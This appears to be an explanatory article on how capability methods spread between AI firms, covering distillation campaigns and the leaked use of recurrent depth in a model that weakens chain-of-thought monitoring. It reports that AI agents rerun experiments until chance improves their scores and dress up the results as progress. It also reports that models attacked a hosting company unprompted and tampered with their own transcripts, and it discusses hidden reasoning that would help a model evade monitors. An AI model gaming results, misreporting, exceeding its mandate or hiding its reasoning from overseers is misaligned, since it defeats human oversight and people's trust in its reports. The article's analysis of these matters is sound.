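# Diplomacy over AI methods: what governments do when a new way of building more capable models spreads between firms

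## What is a capability method, and how can governments act on one?

A capability method is a way of training or designing an artificial intelligence (AI) model that mainly serves to make models more capable or cheaper. It might be a new arrangement of the calculations inside a model, or a better way of rewarding correct answers during training. AI firms compete partly through such methods and keep many of them secret. A rival in another country that hears of a method, or works it out independently, can use it without importing anything. Governments designed most of their technology controls for goods, so these controls are hard to apply to methods.

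No treaty in force limits which methods a firm may use to train a model. The only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), is a convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. It has not taken effect. That requires five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to an encyclopedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, by the European Union.

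Further ratifications would do little to regulate methods. The convention imposes no duties specific to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* notes that it also exempts national security and most research and development on systems not yet available for general use. Firms work out new methods at that stage. Some researchers want a much stronger agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research.

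### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with the text a user enters. The text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the one before, and the last layer predicts the next word. Training sets the weights. The developer's software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights very slightly to make the prediction more accurate. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

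The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages, and a new method can enter at almost any of them. It can change the architecture, which is the plan of a model's layers and how information moves between them. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture with an "attention" mechanism for picking out the words that matter most to a passage's meaning. A firm that finds a better architecture can build a more capable model with the same chips.

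Developers also gather text from across the internet to use as training data, and remove duplicates and harmful material. Even when the text is public, a firm may keep its filtering method secret.

In pre-training, the long first stage of learning, the model works through its training text for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. One famous method at this stage is little more than a ratio for dividing a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text.

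Post-training makes the resulting general model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. People can judge the outputs, or a program can check them when answers are plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics or coding. Post-training also includes distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

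A developer can also let the finished model compute for longer when someone asks it a question. "Reasoning" models do this by writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube". The reasoning model works through the riddle line by line, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly answers "coffee bean".

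For most of the past decade, gains in AI capability came largely from bigger training runs. Since January 2025, according to the same survey, they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Post-training needs less computation than pre-training, so a government that monitored only the largest pre-training runs would miss a growing share of the progress.

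*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives the standard figure for how much methods matter next to chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. Researchers disagree about what this figure means, although it sounds like a steady stream of inventions.

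*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. These were the move from an older design to the transformer and a better ratio of model size to training text, which the field calls "Chinchilla" after the model that demonstrated it. Both changes bring larger gains as training runs grow, so some of what looks like a flow of new ideas may be the effect of more chips. The estimate shows that very few ideas can account for most of the gains, but it relies on extrapolation and doesn't cover reasoning models, so it cannot settle how much secret methods matter now.

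Researchers at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind published both of those ideas openly, so other firms did not have to steal them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that firms increasingly keep such insights unpublished for commercial reasons.

### Chips, weights, data and methods

The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that Chinese companies might acquire models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware from American AI firms by intrusion or through insiders. A state would need a different way to control each of these.

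Chips are the easiest to control because only a handful of companies make the advanced ones, and finished chips have to be shipped and can be counted by customs officers. A model's weights are a very large file, but their owner can keep them on a few guarded servers, and a thief has to copy them from there. Data is a mixed case, since no state can recall text that is already public, but the owner of a carefully built private dataset can lock it up.

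A method has no such single location. It exists in code, in documents, in chat messages and in the heads of the people who worked on it. Some methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, fit into a few lines of code, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to pass them on. An engineer who moves to a firm abroad takes them along, and no customs form records it. (The objects also overlap: someone who steals a model's weights can work out from them some of the methods behind the model.)

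Two firms can also find the same method separately, and the means to do so are widespread. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations used in two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese firm DeepSeek's V3. About half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns but far too few for any government to detect reliably. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people are able to contribute at the frontier. Toner warned the senators against assuming that Chinese advances rest on theft alone, because Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". The appearance of the same method at two firms therefore does not by itself show that one took it from the other.

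Methods are hard to keep secret, but firms can protect them to some degree. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection. The lower levels are mostly ordinary good practice, such as telling each employee only what the job requires. The upper levels, meant to keep out capable foreign intelligence services, could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which few firms would accept willingly. Barnett and Scher think that securing methods probably gets less attention at present than securing weights.

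Controlling chips also gives governments some indirect influence over methods. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, as Scher notes, so a firm has to test a method at scale to know whether it will improve a leading model. Export controls on chips cannot stop a foreign firm from learning a method, but they can delay it in finding out whether the method works and make the method more expensive to use.

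### Where capability runs into safety

Whether a method "mainly affects capability" is a matter of degree. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their own term, "algorithmic insights", to include anything that materially improves a system's efficiency, performance or "other desirable features". A government that wants to regulate dangerous methods and leave ordinary engineering alone needs a narrower definition.

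Reinforcement learning from human ratings makes a model more useful to customers, and developers also use it to stop the model from giving harmful answers. Developers adopted the chain of thought because it raised scores in mathematics and coding, and it also happened to let outsiders read the model's reasoning. In the riddle example, anyone can see that the model considered a candle and why it dropped the idea. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what goes on inside a model, but it helps monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing or about to do.

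A method can also make a model harder to monitor. Recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same layers several times before it writes the next word, moves more of the reasoning inside the model, where nobody can simply read it. A firm could adopt it purely for performance and truthfully describe it as an efficiency gain. Whether the change counts as a commercial detail or a safety matter depends on how much harder the model becomes to monitor, which usually only the firm can measure.

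### The tools

Governments have roughly seven ways to act on a method, and they designed none of them for the purpose.

- Disclosure duties oblige a firm to tell a regulator or the public something about how it built a model.
- Trade-secret law lets a firm go to court against someone who obtained its valuable information dishonestly, provided the firm had kept that information secret.
- Export controls require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad.
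- Sanctions freeze the assets of a named firm or person, or forbid others to deal with them.
- A diplomatic protest, or demarche, is a formal statement of concern from one government to another.
- Talks allow officials to trade information or to bargain, and may or may not end in a written text.
- A treaty binds the states that ratify it, once enough of them have done so.

Governments have sometimes used export controls and secrecy law to restrict intangible things. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its common list. Scher regards this as the closest precedent for joint controls on a category of software. The US Atomic Energy Act goes further and treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified by default, no matter who comes up with it. The Act therefore controls ideas, but only within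 one country and in a field where few people need those ideas for their ordinary work.

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1995 agreement on intellectual property, already requires members to protect trade secrets. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) recounts how the United States tried and failed to have them recognised as property during the negotiations. Article 39 refers only to "undisclosed information" and obliges members to offer a remedy when someone obtains it through dishonest commercial practices. A firm that independently reinvents a rival's method has done nothing dishonest, so the rival has no claim under Article 39. Kilic also argues that companies increasingly cite trade secrecy to refuse requests for information about their AI systems, which brings trade-secret law into conflict with disclosure duties.

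### The offices involved

The US Commerce Department administers export controls on most commercial technology and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI firms on testing. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, who often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. When it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*), it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. These tests can show what a model does but may reveal little about how the firm trained it.

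CAISI's position is unsettled. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The next month, its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the post, according to *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews based on a Reuters story.

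The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. Firms must register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before offering them to the Chinese public.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research body with no regulatory powers. It tests advanced models and hosts the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the report's Office of the Chair. The report finds that policymakers know little about how firms develop most of their advanced models, and least about the models that firms use only internally.

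## How do rival firms get hold of an undisclosed method, and how fast?

A rival firm starts out knowing about as little of an undisclosed method as a regulator does, but it has more ways to learn. It can read a paper, hire someone who knows the method, hear of it through a leak, steal documents, or work the method out for itself. It can also train its own model on answers from the first firm's model, which is called distillation. This gives the rival some of what the method produces without revealing the method. American officials complain about distillation more than any other route.

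### Publication

The best-documented models were built largely with published methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the analysis behind Scher's figure on small experiments, Barnett (2025) used the papers on Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 to list 36 methods used in their pre-training. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 methods listed for V3, and its engineers could read about the other 12. Even five may overstate DeepSeek's share, because firms tend to cite their own work.

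DeepSeek also publishes a good deal about its own methods. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the company trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips by fitting the software closely to the hardware.

A paper of this kind describes the method, often in enough detail for a competent team to repeat it. It is also the best evidence a government could hope for, since officials can read it on the same day as rival firms. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects open scientific literature for its nuclear safeguards work, and Scher thinks the practice would carry over to AI. But publication cannot spread a method its owner keeps secret until someone else finds and publishes it.

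### Staff, leaks and theft

Engineers who change jobs bring knowledge that a paper would leave out, such as which experiments failed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counts returning researchers among the American sources of Chinese capability. It also lists espionage, smuggled chips, distillation and purchased training environments, which are ready-made practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

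Governments can often find out that someone has changed jobs, but not easily what that person told new colleagues, and the move itself is usually legal. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could look for suspicious hiring in financial records and that inspectors could interview researchers. Both ideas are meant for a future agreement that would make some AI research itself illegal.

A leak usually reveals less. It may be a single sentence saying that a certain firm uses a certain approach and that it works. Rivals then know which approach to try, but they still have to build it themselves. If a newspaper reports the leak, officials learn of it when everyone else does, but they can't confirm it unless the firm talks to them. A private leak may leave no trace.

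Theft can give a rival the whole method, in code and internal documents. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Prosecutions produce unusually good evidence because investigators can recover files and access logs, which a court then tests. But they cover only the thefts that somebody noticed, and one indictment cannot show how common theft is.

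### Rediscovery

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. Outsiders had little information about it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions only "speculation about synthetic data and reinforcement learning". In January 2025, about four months after o1, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper describing the reinforcement learning used to train it.

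OpenAI had shown publicly that a model could score much better on hard problems by writing out a long chain of thought. A firm that knows this can commit people and chips to searching for the method, which would otherwise look like a gamble.

The four months are still a rough measure. DeepSeek may have started on the problem before o1 came out, in which case its work took longer. The dates also don't establish that DeepSeek worked alone, since Chinese researchers were training models on o1's answers within two months of its release. Dated experiment records inside the rival firm would settle such a question. Scher points out that research tends to leave such records, but a foreign government would need the firm's consent, a warrant or a spy to see them.

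Rediscovering a method often seems to take very little equipment, since Barnett found that about half of the methods needed no more than eight H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer ran their experiments on one machine with eight much older and weaker chips. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no calculation to check because they were quicker ways of doing the same arithmetic. A researcher could confirm that the answers matched without training a whole model, though some of these methods needed many chips at once. Barnett concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the rate at which rival states invent methods.

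That conclusion needs some care because Barnett counted only experiments that appeared in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and the methods that closed firms such as OpenAI use privately. The list also covers only pre-training, whereas the method behind o1 belongs largely to post-training. The hardware that researchers used for new methods also more than doubled each year, and if that continues, the typical method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

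A small experiment can also understate how good a method is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares small models built with the transformer and with the older design it replaced, measuring how much computation each needed to reach the same accuracy. The older design needed about eight times as much as the transformer at an easy target and about 29 times as much at a harder one. Most of the other changes tested saved less than half of the computation, and the saving stayed about the same as the models grew.

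A lab with few chips would therefore have noticed that the transformer was better without learning how much better it would become. It could have used the method and still gotten only part of the benefit. So chip controls do more to limit what a rival gains from a method than to stop the rival from getting it.

AI agents might make rediscovery cheaper by doing the research themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The yardstick was a recent human invention that neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. (Despite the name, it involves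 no copying from a rival.)

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% once Epoch accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training, and even that gain seems to have come from older techniques that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look like progress.

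In follow-up tests, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently learned the human method from their training data, and Epoch separately gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of the three matched the paper's result. A leaked description may therefore be less useful than it sounds, at least to an AI agent, because carrying out the method was hard even for models that had learned it or been given it. But the tests covered only one method, and a skilled human team might have done far better. The tests also differed from a real race, in which a rival has seen a competitor succeed and can guess what kind of method to look for.

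### Distillation, step by step

Distillation trains a weaker model, called the student, on answers from a stronger one, called the teacher. The developer writes or collects questions, puts them to the teacher, and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones and turns the rest into training examples, each pairing a question with its answer. The student then learns to predict the teacher's words, just as it would learn to predict any other training text. With enough examples, it begins to handle similar questions much as the teacher does.

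Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small case from a November 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with the company's cheaper GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual training examples. They then used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

The Shanghai team never learned how OpenAI had produced o1. The answers showed how o1 dealt with particular problems, and that was enough to teach Qwen to imitate it. The team could also reuse the file of answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to developers who are short of computing power, because they pay for a difficult answer once and can train on it as often as they like. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers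 dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

A rival can learn more from a model's answers when they include its reasoning. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, told Reuters (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026) that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than teaching it the answer. A teacher model that writes out its steps provides training material for both. This is one reason a readable chain of thought, which helps people monitor a model, is also commercially valuable to a competitor.

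Teacher models have other uses too. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, and trained a smaller model to organise such teams.

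These cases come from a Reuters review, published in November 2026, of more than 300 Chinese documents, including research papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and official papers. The review is good evidence that the practice has moved from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, but much weaker evidence about the leading Chinese models. People who distil a rival's model in breach of its terms of service have little reason to say so in a paper, so a search of open documents will mostly find academics and less cautious companies. Several of the examples also involve teacher models that were no longer the best available when the papers appeared, and a count of documents doesn't show how much any student model improved.

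The word "distillation" causes some confusion because it is a standard technique that firms also routinely use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Reuters' earlier review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents with military links includes a 2024 paper on shrinking an image-processing model to run on a drone, which doesn't require an American model to learn from. The Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Distillation is not illegal, Reuters notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

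### What the American firms can see

The firm that runs the teacher model is best placed to detect distillation, because the requests arrive on its own servers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and a reply) with its model, Claude.

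| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests concentrated on | What linked the accounts to the developer, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning; grading answers against set criteria; politically safe versions of sensitive questions | request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by AI agents; coding; data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images | request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
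| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by AI agents; use of tools | request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted the firm's public product plans |

The grading requests go beyond copying answers. In reinforcement learning, something has to judge the student model's attempts, and Anthropic believes Claude was doing that here. The student could then improve through its own practice, guided by Claude's standards.

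Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting answers from Claude, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model. No other route starts so quickly, although a firm still has to train its own model on the answers it collects.

According to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with its models between April 22 and June 5. That is roughly 640,000 exchanges a day, and the overall count is well over that of the three earlier campaigns combined.

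The numbers are large, but they measure how much each firm collected, not how much it benefited. The Shanghai team made a usable training set from 5,000 answers, so DeepSeek's 150,000 might have been worth more to it than MiniMax's 13 million were to MiniMax, depending on how carefully each firm chose its questions and how it used the answers. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions and said that other companies had seen the same activity in some cases, but it did not publish the records behind its conclusions. It also has a stake in the matter, since it competes with these firms and used the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

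A government that wants evidence of distillation thus depends heavily on private companies. Anthropic shares technical indicators with the authorities, but officials have no independent way to check them. Account records can also miss distillation. Uren describes resellers who sell logs of their customers' exchanges to Chinese model makers, so a developer can train on Claude's answers to other people's questions.

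The October 2026 allegations about GPT-6 Astra rest on less public evidence. OpenAI released the model in early September. On September 30 it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Four weeks later, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* alleged that both DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on Astra. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) relayed that the models in question were DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on October 17, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few days later.

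If the account is right, some of Astra's abilities reached a competing product in about six weeks. The Information relied on unnamed people with direct knowledge, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) noted that no public technical evidence confirmed the claims. The Trump administration had made a similar allegation in July, that Moonshot built an earlier model, Kimi K3, through distillation. Moonshot denied it at the time and credited its own innovations.

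### How far behind are the followers?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models use different measures. Bloomberg's research arm compares performance, and estimates that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap was 9% in May and averaged 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months.

Other estimates are in months. In a report, Mozilla measured Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, as four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

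All of these compare finished models, which depend on their makers' chips, data and engineering as well as their methods. A four-month gap between models therefore does not mean that any given method took four months to reach a rival. The trailing firm might have known the method all along but lacked the computing power to use it well.

tilmanr and Schaeffer object to the question itself. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American firms slowed down, which today's figure cannot tell them. A Chinese developer that depends on American outputs would soon run short of anything new to copy. One that advances with its own chips, researchers and data would keep going and might catch up. The answer turns on how much of the progress so far came from distillation, and the two sides disagree about that.

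### How much does distillation explain?

A US official familiar with talks between the American and Chinese governments in July 2026 told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a middle position, that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. American firms may also be copying Chinese models. China's commerce ministry asserted in July that many had distilled them, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

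The best evidence against the American view is that DeepSeek made large gains in model architecture and in spreading training over thousands of chips. Distillation cannot transfer these methods, because a model's answers do not reveal them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. It attributes the difference partly to V3's design, including a "mixture of experts" arrangement that uses only a fraction of the model's weights for each word.

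Some people doubt DeepSeek's training figures. The comparison also predates the large campaigns that Anthropic described, so it shows that a Chinese firm could innovate in 2024 but not what narrowed the gap in 2026. A firm can also combine better engineering with distillation by running an efficient training process on copied answers.

The strongest support for the American view is the effort the developers apparently made, since firms do not usually hold millions of exchanges with a competitor's product unless they expect to benefit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign firms release models that only appear to match American ones, at a fraction of the cost. If so, benchmark scores overstate how far those firms have caught up, and some of the narrowing of the gap that Washington blames on distillation is not a real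 gain in ability. Reuters likewise notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

Events may not settle the argument either. If American firms cut off access to their models and Chinese progress then slowed, that would ordinarily support the official's view. But Washington also announced tighter limits on chip sales in November 2026, and either change could cause a slowdown. Training the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, would be a cleaner test, but only the Chinese developers have the records to do that.

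## What happened when OpenAI's use of recurrent depth became known?

Two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, a leak revealed how OpenAI had built it. On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique, which OpenAI had not announced, had improved Astra's performance and would also make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra is hard to monitor*, the technique was recurrent depth, which researchers also call a looped transformer. The warning about monitoring came from one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development.

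Researchers had already published papers on recurrent depth, and Amir Efrati, a reporter at The Information, linked OpenAI's version to one of them. The news that a leading firm had found the method worth using in its flagship model gave rivals a better reason to try it.

### How recurrent depth works

A language model passes the text through its stack of layers once for each word it writes, which limits how much it can work out before writing that word. Researchers call this limit the model's depth. The chain of thought gets around the limit because the model reads back what it has written. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing out your working for a difficult maths problem.

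In an ordinary transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It can return to the earlier layers only as written words, so a long enough sequence of reasoning has to pass through text, which people can usually read.

Suppose a developer makes a 60-layer model run its middle 20 layers three times before producing each word. The model then runs 100 layers in sequence (20 + 60 + 20), but it still has only 60 layers' worth of weights because it reuses the middle ones.

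The developer gets some of the ability of a deeper model without the memory needed to store one. But the extra passes mean that each word takes 100 layers of calculation instead of 60, so the looped model saves computing power only if it writes less. If the ordinary version writes 1,000 words of reasoning, the looped version must write fewer than 600 to use less computing power. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that the method can make models considerably more efficient, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of the best ones.

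The looped model writes down less of its reasoning, and nobody can check the part it leaves out. If each layer does one step of reasoning, the 60-layer model has to write down part of an 80-step problem, while the looped version can do all of it internally. The developer can also raise the number of loops. With 50 passes through its middle layers, the same model would do 1,040 layers of work before each word. Researchers call this internal reasoning "neuralese". Nobody has shown that Astra reasons this way, and it may be difficult to train a model to use so many loops.

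### A warning that both sides had signed

A paper by Korbak and colleagues had warned about such architectures in July 2025. Its 41 authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as well as Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research, who would be among OpenAI's sharpest critics in 2026. Others worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute.

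They gave two reasons why a chain of thought can expose a model's bad intentions. On hard tasks, the model cannot finish without writing its reasoning down. On easier tasks, it often writes its reasoning down anyway, but training could weaken this tendency. Recurrent depth undermines the first, more dependable reason because it lets a model do harder tasks without writing its reasoning down.

The paper recommended that developers test how monitorable their models are and publish the results in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. It also suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture if people could not monitor its chain of thought, and record the decision there. The Frontier Model Forum, which is funded by the industry's largest developers, also recommended published tests as an industry norm in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of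 Thought Monitorability* (2026).

None of this amounted to a ban. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry, as Kahn reported. But the 2025 paper gave its authors' views, not their employers', and cautioned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form might get in the way of better safety methods.

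OpenAI had made one relevant promise, which was not to directly optimise the chains of thought of its leading reasoning models, for example by training the models to make them shorter or tidier. It reaffirmed this in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Recurrent depth does not break the promise, because it changes how much a model needs to write, not what the developer rewards it for writing.

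### What the critics feared

The leak came at a bad time for OpenAI. In July, several of its models had attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Greenblatt had helped investigate the attack, and the investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened.

Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said he did not know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, quotes him as worrying that OpenAI could push the technique further, greatly increasing the recurrence and making the chain of thought useless.

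Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said the reported change might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He too thought that Astra probably made only limited use of the method and still depended on written reasoning. He feared that OpenAI would scale up the hidden reasoning until a model wrote down almost none of its thinking. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had already tampered with their own transcripts, and Greenblatt argued that extensive hidden reasoning would have made it much easier for them to construct a false account.

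Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was more concerned with competition between firms. A firm that gives up a readable chain of thought gets all of the extra performance but bears only part of the risk, because others might also suffer if the model misbehaves. Mowshowitz argued that if more loops work better, firms are unlikely to stay at a few, and that it may take a law to prevent a race to the bottom. He thought voluntary commitments would have to come first, because governments were not ready.

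Some people at OpenAI questioned the premise. Joshua Achiam wrote that the chain of thought had always been too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety, and that keeping it legible should not become a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Shavit's point seems stronger for the next year or two. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had described reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Achiam's argument counts more against basing long-term policy on the chain of thought.

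Achiam also objected to the news coverage. He argued that publishing a leading firm's technical methods speeds their spread, and that an outlet should do it only when the public interest is extraordinary. The leak probably helped rivals somewhat. But without it, outside researchers would have had no particular reason to ask about Astra's depth before its release, and OpenAI might not have said anything about it.

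### Does Pachocki's reply answer them?

Pachocki responded about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that he did not want confused reporting to start "a race into unmonitorability". He said OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a computation depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture.

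His warning about a race was sensible, whatever one thinks of his defence. If competitors believed that OpenAI had already given up on readable reasoning, they would have less reason to hold back themselves. The story had reached the Chinese business press by September 3, when Yicai explained the loops and Pachocki's reply in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026).

The figure he gave addresses the worst fear about Astra itself. GPT-4 could do little in one step, as Hashim points out, so a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning. Several critics accepted this. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but later said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, though he still feared a slippery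 slope towards many loops.

One could fairly argue that loops are nothing special at this scale, since a developer could double a model's depth by adding layers and hardly anyone would call that a scandal. But ordinary layers take up memory, which makes a very deep model expensive. Loops avoid part of that expense, so they make further increases in depth more tempting.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt were mostly worried about those further increases, and Pachocki's figure does not rule them out because it describes only the present. Even a model "within a factor of two" could use a real and useful amount of recurrence. In the invented 60-layer model, running a third of the layers three times raises the depth by only two-thirds, and Pachocki did not deny that Astra used some recurrence.

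GPT-4 is also hard to compare against, because OpenAI did not publish its architecture when it released the model. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, would have shown more clearly what had changed. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the leak, suggests that companies express depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, which would let anyone calculate the baseline. It recommends a measure from Google DeepMind called "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation a model can run without writing anything readable.

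Depth only partly determines how easily a model can be monitored. Two models of equal depth can differ in how much they accomplish with it. OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra had become harder to monitor, and the depth figure does not explain why.

### How much harder is Astra to monitor?

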